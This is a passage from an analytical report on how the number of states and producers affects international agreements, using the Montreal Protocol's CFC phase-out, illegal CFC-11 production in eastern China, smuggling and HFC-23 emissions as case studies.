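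The results differ more between columns than within them. The worlds with fewer states had deeper agreements that also covered a larger share of capacity. This fits the general case for small numbers, but the simulations changed the number of states and the spread of their sizes together, so they cannot separate the two effects. Stone and colleagues attributed the difference to the very small states, which a leader can keep in the coalition only by asking for little.

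Stone and colleagues also let the leader spend resources to exclude non-contributors from the benefits. The leader prefers to do this if exclusion takes few enough resources, and more dominant leaders are willing to spend more on it. Every state then contributes, because free riders get nothing. American trade policy after the Second World War fits this result poorly. The United States was unusually dominant, yet it built institutions that were open to many countries. They explained that it needed strong allies against the Soviet Union and so could not risk discriminating among them. That is plausible, but it means that rivalry with the Soviet Union shaped these institutions more than American dominance did.

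Their test of a credible threat is also weaker than Barrett's. They checked that the leader would not prefer to expel a member that cheats and continue without it, but they conceded that their agreements are not fully renegotiation-proof, so some of their coalitions might fail under his stricter test.

### One rule for everyone, or different rules

The trade-off between breadth and depth may come from assuming that all members must do the same thing. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, made this criticism of both Stone and colleagues and an earlier model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. In the earlier model, states vote on a single limit for everyone. For example, eleven states might be numbered from state 1, which wants the strictest limit on pollution, to state 11, which wants the loosest. If all eleven vote by simple majority,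 they adopt the limit state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 form the group, they adopt the stricter limit state 3 prefers.

Gilligan's model lets states bargain over a separate limit for each member, so a reluctant state can join and make a modest cut without any other member having to do less. The trade-off between wide membership and deep cuts disappears, and leaving states out only reduces the number that cooperate. Gilligan pointed to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 states founded in 1947. They included about 60 percent of the market economies of the time, and some, such as India, were among the most protectionist countries. No core member tried to keep a country out for fear that it would weaken the agreement.

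Stone and colleagues acknowledged that separate quotas could bring every state into their model too. They thought this unrealistic because negotiating a quota for each country takes time and resources, and governments usually settle on a general formula. The disagreement is partly about what states are trying to regulate. Tariffs and emissions can differ between countries, but a complete ban on a weapon must apply to all of them, because an exception for a reluctant state would defeat its purpose. Broad membership is therefore more likely to reduce a regime's depth when the regime needs a common minimum standard than when each state can cut by a different amount.

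### Starting small and admitting others later

If all members must follow a single rule, its supporters can begin without the reluctant states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that agreements that start small and admit members in sequence tend to become deeper than those that start large. The founders set a strict rule, and newcomers must accept it before they get a vote.

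The row of eleven states illustrates why the order matters. Suppose that changing the limit takes two-thirds of the members and that each vote changes it only slightly. States 1 to 5 start with the limit that state 3 prefers and gradually admit everyone else. Once all eleven are in, a change needs eight votes. States 4 to 11 can loosen the limit to the level that state 4 prefers, but no further, because they would lose state 4's vote. If all eleven had instead started together with a very loose limit, they could have tightened it only to the level that state 8 prefers. Starting with the five strictest states therefore leads the same members, under the same voting rule, to a much stricter agreement.

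This advantage depends on the voting rule. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, raises the possibility that a trade-off emerges as a regime grows, even if there was none at the start. Both decide by consensus in practice, so each new member can hold up further cuts in trade barriers.

Reluctant states also need a reason to join. As Gilligan noted, a region that loses a vote in a national legislature must still obey the law, but a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it. The European Union can offer newcomers access to its market. A group that reduces a global danger makes outsiders safer too, so it has nothing comparable to offer unless it gives members some benefit that outsiders don't get. If the technology spreads while the founders are still refining their rules, some of the states they meant to admit later may also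 have built an industry by then that they don't want to restrain.

### Small groups inside large regimes

A regime can also have a large membership and leave the hard bargaining to a few of its members. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler 1992) described how, after 1945, the United States promoted institutions that were open to most countries, with entry requirements that weak and poor states could meet. Yet smaller groups did much of the work of these institutions, and Stone and colleagues cite Kahler for the view that multilateralism generally works only among a few parties that cooperate intensively.

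Countries exchanged tariff cuts in GATT's negotiating rounds, and a principle of equal treatment then extended the cuts to all members. Small countries could wait for concessions that others had negotiated. The large ones tolerated this free riding because making a separate deal with every country would have been a greater burden. The arrangement suited trade because the large economies still gained from it, but it would suit arms control less well if one of the small countries had the weapon being controlled.

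Size can become a problem inside the steering group too. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each set up such a smaller committee. Bailin's *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* cites the economists Bergsten and Henning, who judged that these committees were still too large and too mixed to lead. In her theory, the great powers manage economic crises together instead.

Falkner (2015) describes how proposals for a club of major powers moved from the margins of the climate debate to its centre. Such a club could give the largest emitters a place to bargain within the wider climate regime, but it would reduce free riding only if members received benefits that outsiders did not.

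A small group also has to persuade the states it left out. The University of Stirling's *Minilateralism, effective multilateralism and the global nuclear order* contrasts groups that work within the Non-Proliferation Treaty's processes with those that the United States set up outside them. The outside groups met resistance when they took their ideas to the full membership, because other states thought the groups lacked transparency and legitimacy. Groups working within the treaty's processes could submit working papers and hold open meetings during its conferences, so other members could discuss a proposal before being asked to accept it.

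## Controlling output through a few producers: the CFC phase-out

A treaty that almost every state has joined can still depend on a few companies. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that screens out harmful ultraviolet light. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, report that by 2017 countries had phased out 99 percent of the substances the Protocol controls, and that the amount in the atmosphere was falling. Few regimes have done as well at reaching an agreement, setting strict requirements, securing compliance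 and reducing the harm.

### A few makers and thousands of users

The number of CFC producers depends on which ones are included. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major producers. The largest, the American company DuPont, had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. But nineteen companies formed a joint research panel after DuPont called a meeting of manufacturers in 1972. Industry figures for 1981 in the files of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) list another four in India and Argentina. The Soviet Union and China also made CFCs.

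*International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) lists seven companies that made CFCs or halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) in the United States. If DuPont still had half of American output, its share alone contributed 0.25 to the HHI. The other companies' shares raised the total above 0.25, so the effective number of American producers was below four.

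Only a few countries made CFCs, though most used them. McDonald's output figures for the two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, cover companies that reported to the industry's trade association and omit Soviet and Chinese output.

| Region | 1986 (thousand tonnes) | Share in 1986 | 1987 (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community | 372 | 50% | 376 |
| United States | 238 | 32% | 242 |
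| Other countries | 139 | 19% | 189 |
| Total | 749 | | 807 |

Two negotiating parties accounted for about four-fifths of reported output. But other producers contributed 50,000 of the 58,000 tonnes added in 1987, so the advantage of concentrated production was already shrinking when governments signed the Protocol.

CFC users far outnumbered producers. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, estimated that there were about 5,000 user businesses in the United States alone. They ranged from small refrigeration repair services to large electronics manufacturers. Falkner argued in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that they were too diverse to coordinate as the producers did.

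### Rules for producers instead of users

Most CFCs escape during use or disposal, but McDonald explains that negotiators regulated production and trade rather than use because users were too widely dispersed to monitor. A paper for a UNEP workshop in Washington (UNEP 1986) also pointed out that enforcement costs less when there are fewer companies to regulate.

The Protocol limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as

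consumption = production + imports − exports.

A government can work out how much CFC is used domestically from the records of producers and customs officers. In 1986, for example, the European Community's producers made 371,795 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and exported 111,449 tonnes. That left about 260,000 tonnes, not counting imports, which is close to the Community's figure of 259,250 tonnes for final use.

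The original Protocol required industrial countries to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut them by 20 percent from July 1993 and halve them from July 1998. It weighted each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. A tonne of CFC-113, which was used to clean circuit boards, counted as 0.8 of a tonne of CFC-11, so a country that gave up one tonne of CFC-11 could make 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. Governments and producers could therefore start with whichever cuts were easiest.

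The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then had to choose how to apply the limits at home. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared fees and quotas for producers and importers with bans and equipment rules for users. Collecting a fee from seven producers and the importers would be simple, while rules for users could require substantial resources from regional, state and local agencies. EPA also worried that if it regulated only some uses, growth in the others could push the country over its limit. It decided to give producers and importers tradable quotas, in proportion to their 1986 business.

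Having few producers made the rule easy to enforce, but it also gave those firms a reason to move slowly. Quotas make the product scarce, and the producers can keep the extra money that customers pay. EPA estimated these payments at between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion by 2000, and warned that they could tempt producers to delay substitutes. On its pessimistic assumptions, a two-year delay would have added more than $10 billion. Congress later taxed the windfall, according to Maxwell and Briscoe.

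### Who found the substitutes

A few large firms were well placed to develop replacements because they had the money and had already done some of the work. According to Falkner, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Thirteen producers also pooled their toxicity and environmental tests, and four more had joined by the mid-1990s, though the firms still competed to manufacture the substitutes. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant, before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990.

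The replacements that CFC producers offered mattered most for refrigeration and air conditioning. In other industries, users often found alternatives themselves. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the producers' replacements. Electronics firms such as AT&T and Nortel developed other ways to clean circuit boards or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, although chemical companies had expected it to be the hardest CFC to replace.

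Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to other fluorinated chemicals. In the other 85 percent, users had adopted different technologies, contained the chemicals better, or done without the product. This seriously weakens the idea that the phase-out succeeded because a handful of firms could invent the alternatives. But those firms did make a ban look feasible early on, when governments had to commit.

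Relying on the producers also had drawbacks. They had invested heavily in HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do, and they lobbied to keep them on sale for decades. In the early 1990s, DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American carmakers complained that 140 million cars still needed them for air conditioning. The US government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

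### DuPont's change of position

DuPont had resisted regulation for twelve years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but urged Congress and regulators to wait. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978 anyway. When EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped set up the Alliance to fight them.

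In September 1986 the company supported international limits on the growth of CFC production. It also supported the Protocol that 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published evidence that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later the company announced that it would phase out its CFC production entirely.

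Falkner argues that the 1988 announcement split the industry, made a complete ban possible and affected the American negotiating position. But DuPont did not persuade the US government to support regulation. EPA officials were already saying in 1986, before DuPont's first move, that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont seems more likely to have removed the main domestic obstacle to a policy that part of the government already wanted.

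Germany is a second case. Hoechst, its largest CFC producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and in April 1989 set 1995 as its target. The German government then adopted a plan to cut CFC use by 95 percent by 1995 and pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. But a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut before Hoechst acted, so policymakers and the company influenced each other.

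A large producer could also slow its government down. At the 1990 London conference, the Community proposed to end CFC use by 1997, a date Hoechst could meet. DuPont had doubts about that date, and the United States and Japan held out for 2000, which the parties accepted. In 1992, after substitution had gone faster than expected, they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

### Profit, regulation or science

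Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's first move mainly to its commercial interests, along with alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole and the threat of stricter domestic rules. The loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, in markets that smaller rivals would find hard to enter. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so the new market depended on regulation. The rules also had to be international, because after the aerosol ban American companies had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market while European ones kept selling.

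This account does not explain the timing. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes by then, yet it cut off funding for research on them in the early 1980s. By 1986, the threat of regulation had grown. British scientists had reported the ozone hole in 1985, and a DuPont manager and the director of the Alliance both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. Profit can explain why DuPont preferred a treaty to a long fight, but without the threat of regulation it had no reason to give up CFCs.

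*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) gives the main role to an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers who agreed about the danger. Haas argues that they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the conditions under which other governments and firms had to decide. The events of March 1988 fit this account well. DuPont's own atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland, sat on the Ozone Trends Panel, and he and a colleague recommended ending production as soon as the panel's findings were public. A DuPont witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

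Falkner objects that the panel's report did not require any particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs read the same findings and went on defending the existing limits, and DuPont could have done the same. In his view, DuPont saw where the science was heading and wanted to help design an orderly phase-out. He calls the source of its influence "technological power", meaning that governments had to rely on companies to tell them which cuts were feasible. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont had settled on substitutes in 1986, so the 1988 announcement only sped up a change it had already begun.

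The two moves probably had different causes. The threat of domestic regulation best explains why DuPont dropped its opposition in 1986, since the aircraft measurements that tied chlorine to the ozone hole came a year later. New science best explains the date of the second move. Profit made both moves easier to accept, as did the small size of the business: CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and about 0.5 percent of Hoechst's turnover in the late 1980s. A company that depended on CFCs might have kept opposing regulation despite the same evidence. Concentration made DuPont's position important but did not determine what that position would be.

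### Barring trade with outsiders

The Protocol also restricted trade to stop production from moving to countries that had not joined. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties by January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. They also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from non-parties. They agreed to consider doing the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as televisions. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, a non-party could avoid the restrictions if it followed the Protocol's main rules, and a committee of the parties checked its data.

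This threat depended on nearly all the producing countries joining the treaty. If a large exporter had stayed out, other non-members could have bought CFCs from it. With the exporters in the treaty, a country that refused to join would have to build its own factory and could not sell the output to any member. Andersen and colleagues add that much of the developing world's CFC use took place in factories that were owned by multinationals based in member countries or that made goods for export to those countries.

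The treaty had a limited effect on Taiwan. Two months after the signing, Taiwan removed eight CFCs from a list of products it was encouraging local industry to make, but the Formosa Plastic Company still planned to start production in 1989. Trade sanctions were also weaker against countries with large home markets. China and India had not joined when McDonald wrote, and he believed they were waiting to see what help they would get.

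### Paying for plants to close

The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990 to help developing countries phase out the controlled substances. Industrial countries pay into the fund, and it covers the agreed extra costs for developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of these substances per person. These countries also had ten more years to meet each deadline. Industrial countries accounted for more than 80 percent of CFC consumption at the time, so developing countries could fairly say that they had not caused the problem. Their own use was growing quickly, however, and could have undone the phase-out.

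The Fund had a budget of $240 million for 1991–93, $455 million for 1994–96 and $466 million for 1997–99. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. At first the Fund mostly helped factories switch away from CFCs. In 1999 it turned to the largest remaining producers, and agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production by 2010. The Fund paid in instalments as output fell.

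Diffusion had added producers, but there were still few enough for the Fund to buy them out one country at a time. Buyouts work only if the buyer knows where all the plants are, as later smuggling and illegal production showed. The technology for making substitutes also spread. According to C2ES (2015), a few transnational companies first held the patents on making HFCs, but companies in developing countries later patented their own processes.

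### Would industrial countries have acted anyway?

If Barrett is right that industrial countries would have banned CFCs even without a treaty, the number of producers mattered little. EPA's figures support him. The agency analysed seven sets of controls, including one in which only the United States took part. The value of the skin cancers avoided among Americans born before 2075 ranged from $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, while the costs ranged from $7 billion to $65 billion. The smallest benefit was more than twenty times the largest cost. EPA assumed that without controls at least half the ozone layer would be gone by the end of the twenty-first century, and it put a money value on each life saved, but the benefits would exceed the costs even with large errors in both.

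The United States, Canada and Sweden each acted alone to restrict aerosols in the 1970s. Reported output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to less than 600,000 in 1982. By 1987 it had risen to 806,476, mostly because of growth in other countries and other uses. So even if Barrett is right about rich countries, bans there might not have been enough.

His argument also does not easily explain why Britain and France, along with their main producers, ICI and Atochem, resisted strict limits for years, even though Europeans had as much to lose from ozone depletion as Americans. The high benefits explain why governments would want a ban once they believed the science and expected affordable substitutes. Producers had some control over when that happened, because they could dispute the science and say that no substitute was ready. The small number of producers probably did more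 to bring the ban forward and make it enforceable than to make it worthwhile.

### Methyl bromide: few producers, slow progress

Methyl bromide is a better test, because it comes under the same treaty and also had few makers. Many thousands of growers injected it into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, and exporters fumigated goods with it. Three bromine companies made most of the world's supply: Great Lakes Chemical and Albemarle in the United States and the Dead Sea Bromine Group in Israel. If a small number of producers were enough, this phase-out should have gone at least as smoothly as that of CFCs.

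The phase-out of methyl bromide went more slowly than that of CFCs. The parties brought methyl bromide into the Protocol in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed that industrial countries would stop using it by 2005. They exempted quarantine treatments and the fumigation of goods before shipment. They also allowed "critical use" exemptions where users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. American strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. CFCs also had exemptions, notably for asthma inhalers, but these covered a much smaller part of earlier use.

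One difference between the CFC and methyl bromide cases was what the producers could sell next. DuPont gave up a minor product and hoped to earn more from its replacement. No single chemical could replace methyl bromide on every crop and soil, so the bromine companies had no comparable reason to support a ban. Growers also feared competitors in developing countries such as Mexico, where farmers could use methyl bromide until 2015.

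The critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide also made its users key actors. Regulators can limit total output through three companies, but exemptions require officials to judge each crop and region separately, and growers have a strong incentive to argue that their case is special. Regulators had largely avoided that kind of bargaining with CFCs by capping total output and letting higher prices determine which users switched first.

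## Monitoring many small producers: CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

After 2012, somebody began making CFC-11 again without reporting it, and scientists took about five years to announce that emissions had risen. Factories had used this CFC mostly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. China had reported closing the CFC plants that the Multilateral Fund paid it to shut. The new CFC-11 came from hidden plants and went to small foam makers, which regulators rarely visited, so counting states or licensed producers would not have revealed the problem.

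### Why more sites are harder to police

An inspectorate that can make 30 visits a year can visit every plant in an industry with 30 plants. If the industry instead has 3,000 workshops and inspectors choose at random, each workshop has a 1 percent chance of a visit each year.

Write G for what a firm gains from a year of cheating, p for the chance that inspectors catch it that year, and F for the penalty, including any profit they confiscate. A firm that cares only about money will obey if

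p × F > G, which is the same as F > G / p.

| Number of sites | Chance of a visit | Penalty needed if every visit exposes cheating | Penalty needed if half of visits do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | more than the gain | more than 2 times the gain |
| 300 | 10% | more than 10 times | more than 20 times |
| 3,000 | 1% | more than 100 times | more than 200 times |

Penalties of a hundred times the gain are hard to collect. A workshop worth less than the fine will go bankrupt, and raising the fine beyond what the workshop is worth adds no deterrence. The same calculation applies to AI data centres, though a large data centre is much harder to hide than a foam workshop. Inspectors can improve their chances of catching violators by following tips instead of choosing sites at random, or by monitoring an earlier stage of production that has fewer sites.

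### How scientists noticed

The first evidence came from air samples taken far from any factory. Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of a gas from such samples because

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, assumed that CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average before breaking down in the stratosphere. Without new emissions, about 1.7 percent would therefore disappear each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.85 percent a year, so emissions must have replaced roughly half of what was lost. Most of these emissions presumably leaked from old foam, which still held a large stock of the gas.

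From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by only 0.4 percent a year. A simple model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes put average emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 tonnes for 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

Changes in the winds could have caused part of this slowdown by carrying less CFC-11 to the heights where it breaks down. When Montzka and colleagues ran more detailed models with recorded weather, they found that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But they could not reproduce the measurements with constant emissions. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 percent, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii,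 autumn air from eastern Asia carried extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases, a pattern not seen before 2013.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that unreported production was the most likely explanation for the measurements. The main innocent alternative was old foam. In 2008, foam and other products still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, which escapes as they age or as builders demolish old walls. But for this to explain the measurements, the fraction escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which had installed most of the foam in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

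This method works for any number of workshops because it measures their combined emissions. But it cannot identify individual workshops, and it needs several years of data to distinguish a real change in emissions from the effects of weather.

### Tracing part of the rise to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country a gas came from. Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, told Eos that the signal grows more diffuse with distance from the source. He and his colleagues used two closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that concentrations at these stations spiked as polluted air passed overhead, and that the spikes grew after 2012.

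To estimate emissions from these spikes, the researchers combined the measurements with weather data and simulated how plumes travel. They then worked backwards to the pattern of emissions that best matched the stations' readings. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes (give or take about 3,000) more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This regional increase made up about 40 to 60 percent of the global rise and came mostly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

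Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their regions. But much of South Asia, the Middle East, Africa and South America had no station close enough to show whether emissions had risen there. The two East Asian stations cover well only the part of China where about 35 percent of its people live. The unexplained 40 to 60 percent may therefore have come from other parts of China, other countries, or both. Part of it may also reflect errors in the global estimate.

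### What investigators found among foam makers

By then, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that often works undercover, had contacted 25 producers of foam or its ingredients, 18 of which were using CFC-11, according to the trade publication Global Insulation. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) placed these companies in ten provinces and, based on conversations with their executives, called the practice common across the industry. VASA's *Crackdown on illegal CFCs* (2018) reports that laboratories later found CFC-11 in three foam samples from factories EIA had investigated.

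Eighteen out of 25 is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry, because EIA didn't choose the companies at random and sellers may exaggerate what they can supply. The group's estimate of total emissions is more useful, because scientists could compare it with atmospheric measurements. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) gives it as 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year for 2012–2017. That falls within Montzka and colleagues' range of 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes for the global increase, but the estimate depends on the companies' accounts being typical.

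Company sources told EIA that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Regulation had probably widened the price difference. China tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012, and a year later it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the substitute that many foam makers had adopted. The Montreal Protocol required this phase-out, although some small firms could not yet afford the next substitute. According to Yang, EIA hypothesized that the new standards and the phase-out pushed up HCFC prices and led manufacturers to switch back to CFC-11.

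The industry's structure helped hide the switch. Small and medium-sized firms dominate foam making, and many buy a liquid premixed with the chemical that forms the bubbles. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that inspectors rarely visited, and that owners thought they could easily hide the evidence when inspectors came. One factory kept legal chemicals to show inspectors, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*. CFC-11 producers also moved often, which PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) compares to guerrilla tactics.

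### What China said and did

At a meeting of the Protocol's parties in July 2018, China praised the atmospheric research but denounced EIA's report as baseless. Its officials had checked 19 companies that EIA had named to them. They said that nine showed no sign of CFC-11, one was waiting for test results and nine were still under investigation. By November, however, the government had acknowledged its "extremely weak" system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances and described a national enforcement campaign.

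UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) reproduces the government's own account of its inspections. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and tested products from 394 of them. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that inspectors found CFC-11 at ten companies. After laboratory tests, the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan. In the summer of 2019, they inspected another 656 companies, tested 322, and sent samples from 37 for further analysis.

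Ten out of 1,172 is less than 1 percent, against 72 percent of the companies that EIA contacted. The true figure was probably in between. The inspectors arrived after the story had made international news, so companies had time to clear out their stocks. The inspectors also tested only about a third of the places they visited. EIA thought that much of the production took place in unregistered businesses, which would not have been on an inspector's list.

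In one prosecution, the penalty was far below the ones in the table. According to EIA, the authorities fined a company 700,000 yuan and confiscated 1.4 million yuan of profit. Cooling Post reports that the company had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11. If the authorities found all the profit, the total penalty was 1.5 times the gain. By the formula above, this deters a firm only if it expects a more than two in three chance of being caught. With a 1 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have needed to exceed 140 million yuan. Prison sentences and lost customers can also deter firms, so the money alone understates the total deterrent.

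The authorities also found three hidden CFC-11 plants, one behind a seafood workshop and two inside idle factories. They seized about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 and 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride (CTC), its main raw material. The Protocol's technical experts had estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, and Cooling Post quotes EIA's Clare Perry as saying the three sites were too small to account for it. If the experts' estimate was even roughly right, the authorities either never found most of the production or never announced that they had.

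China then turned to a stage of production with far fewer sites. Only 16 known companies in the country generated CTC, as a by-product of other chemicals. From June 2019 the environment ministry stationed supervisors at all 16 to follow the CTC from production to sale. By the end of September it had sent 320 people in two-week shifts. It also ordered the companies to install meters that report CTC production continuously, and seven had installed them by then.

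Carbon tetrachloride (CTC) was a sensible chokepoint to choose, and it is surprising that nobody had monitored it properly before. Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes about 1.1 tonnes of CTC, so making 40,000 tonnes a year would have required about 45,000 tonnes of CTC. If most of that came from the known companies, nobody had noticed a large diversion at 16 sites.

China Daily reports that the authorities uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and destroyed 84 tonnes. But the experts' lower estimate implies that illegal plants made more than 84 tonnes a day.

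Once the emissions had come to light, it helped that the other parties could press a single government, because they could not have put similar pressure directly on thousands of foam makers. China's government had reasons to protect its reputation and its funding. In July 2018, Japan warned that it might struggle to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFC-11.

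### The fall in emissions

Measurements from two global networks then showed worldwide emissions falling quickly, by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes (26 percent) between 2018 and 2019. The table gives emissions in thousands of tonnes a year, corrected for changes in the winds.

| | 2008–2012 | Years of high emissions | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 5 | 69 ± 5 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 5 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

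Uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the air could shift all the global emissions estimates up or down together, but it hardly affects the changes between them. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. The remaining 10 to 70 percent happened elsewhere, and nobody has established where.

Enforcement probably caused much of the drop in emissions, which came soon after the exposure and the crackdown. But emissions of CTC and CFC-12, which illegal CFC-11 plants may also release, fell in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the national inspections began.

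A return to the level of 2008–2012 doesn't prove that illegal production had stopped either, because emissions should have fallen below that level as old foam lost its CFC-11. Depending on how fast that decline should have been, emissions in 2019 could still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above the expected level. Foam also traps most of the CFC-11 that goes into it. The illegal production may have added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the stock in foam worldwide, which will leak out over decades. The damage to the ozone layer should still be small if production does not resume.

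The parties responded by looking for ways to measure the air in more regions. China said it would start building its own monitoring stations in 2021 and begin measurements in 2022. More stations would reduce the unmonitored area, but regulators would still need someone on the ground to find each plant.

By 2023, scientists had also shown that emissions of five less common CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020. Some of this increase may be legal, because the Protocol allows companies to use CFCs as raw materials for other chemicals and does not fully control by-products. Yang reports that rising levels of methyl bromide and of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, drew attention to China again in 2023 and 2024. Rising levels alone do not prove a violation, since methyl bromide still has exempt uses and natural sources.

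### Smuggling in the 1990s

An earlier black market in CFCs also involved many small offenders, but governments knew where most of the chemical came from. After the 1996 phase-out deadline for industrial countries, developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and Russia missed its deadline. American drivers still needed CFCs for their air conditioners, and a federal tax had made the legal supply expensive. Smugglers shipped new CFCs into the United States, often labelled as recycled material, which was still legal to import. Customs officers could not easily tell new and recycled CFCs apart because they are the same chemical.

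Each smuggled shipment was small compared with the other goods passing through a port, so inspection alone was a poor defence. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, so that officials could compare one country's records with another's. The smugglers were numerous and hard to find, but Russia had only a few remaining CFC factories, in known places. Western donors also paid Russia to close them, and it did so by the end of 2000. When CFC-11 was made after 2012, there was no similarly small group of known factories to close.

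Smuggling of ozone-depleting substances has continued as newer phase-outs have created shortages. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, Chinese authorities seized 2.7 tonnes of HCFC-22, a refrigerant, in February 2023 that an exporter had hidden in a shipment to Iraq.

### HFC-23: few plants and poor compliance

HFC-23 is a test of whether a small number of sites would have been enough to control emissions. It forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make HCFC-22, and it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The factories are large chemical plants that can capture and burn it, and there are relatively few of them. In China, for example, ten HCFC-22 producers set up a joint hotline for reports of illegal CFC production, according to the account UNEP circulated.

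China and India made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, and both had announced programmes to destroy its by-product, HFC-23. Their reported measures implied that global HFC-23 emissions should have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Air samples instead showed emissions rising to about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest recorded until then. Emissions peaked at about 17,300 tonnes in 2019. From 2020, an amendment to the Protocol required its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Emissions were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, roughly five times what countries had reported for 2021.

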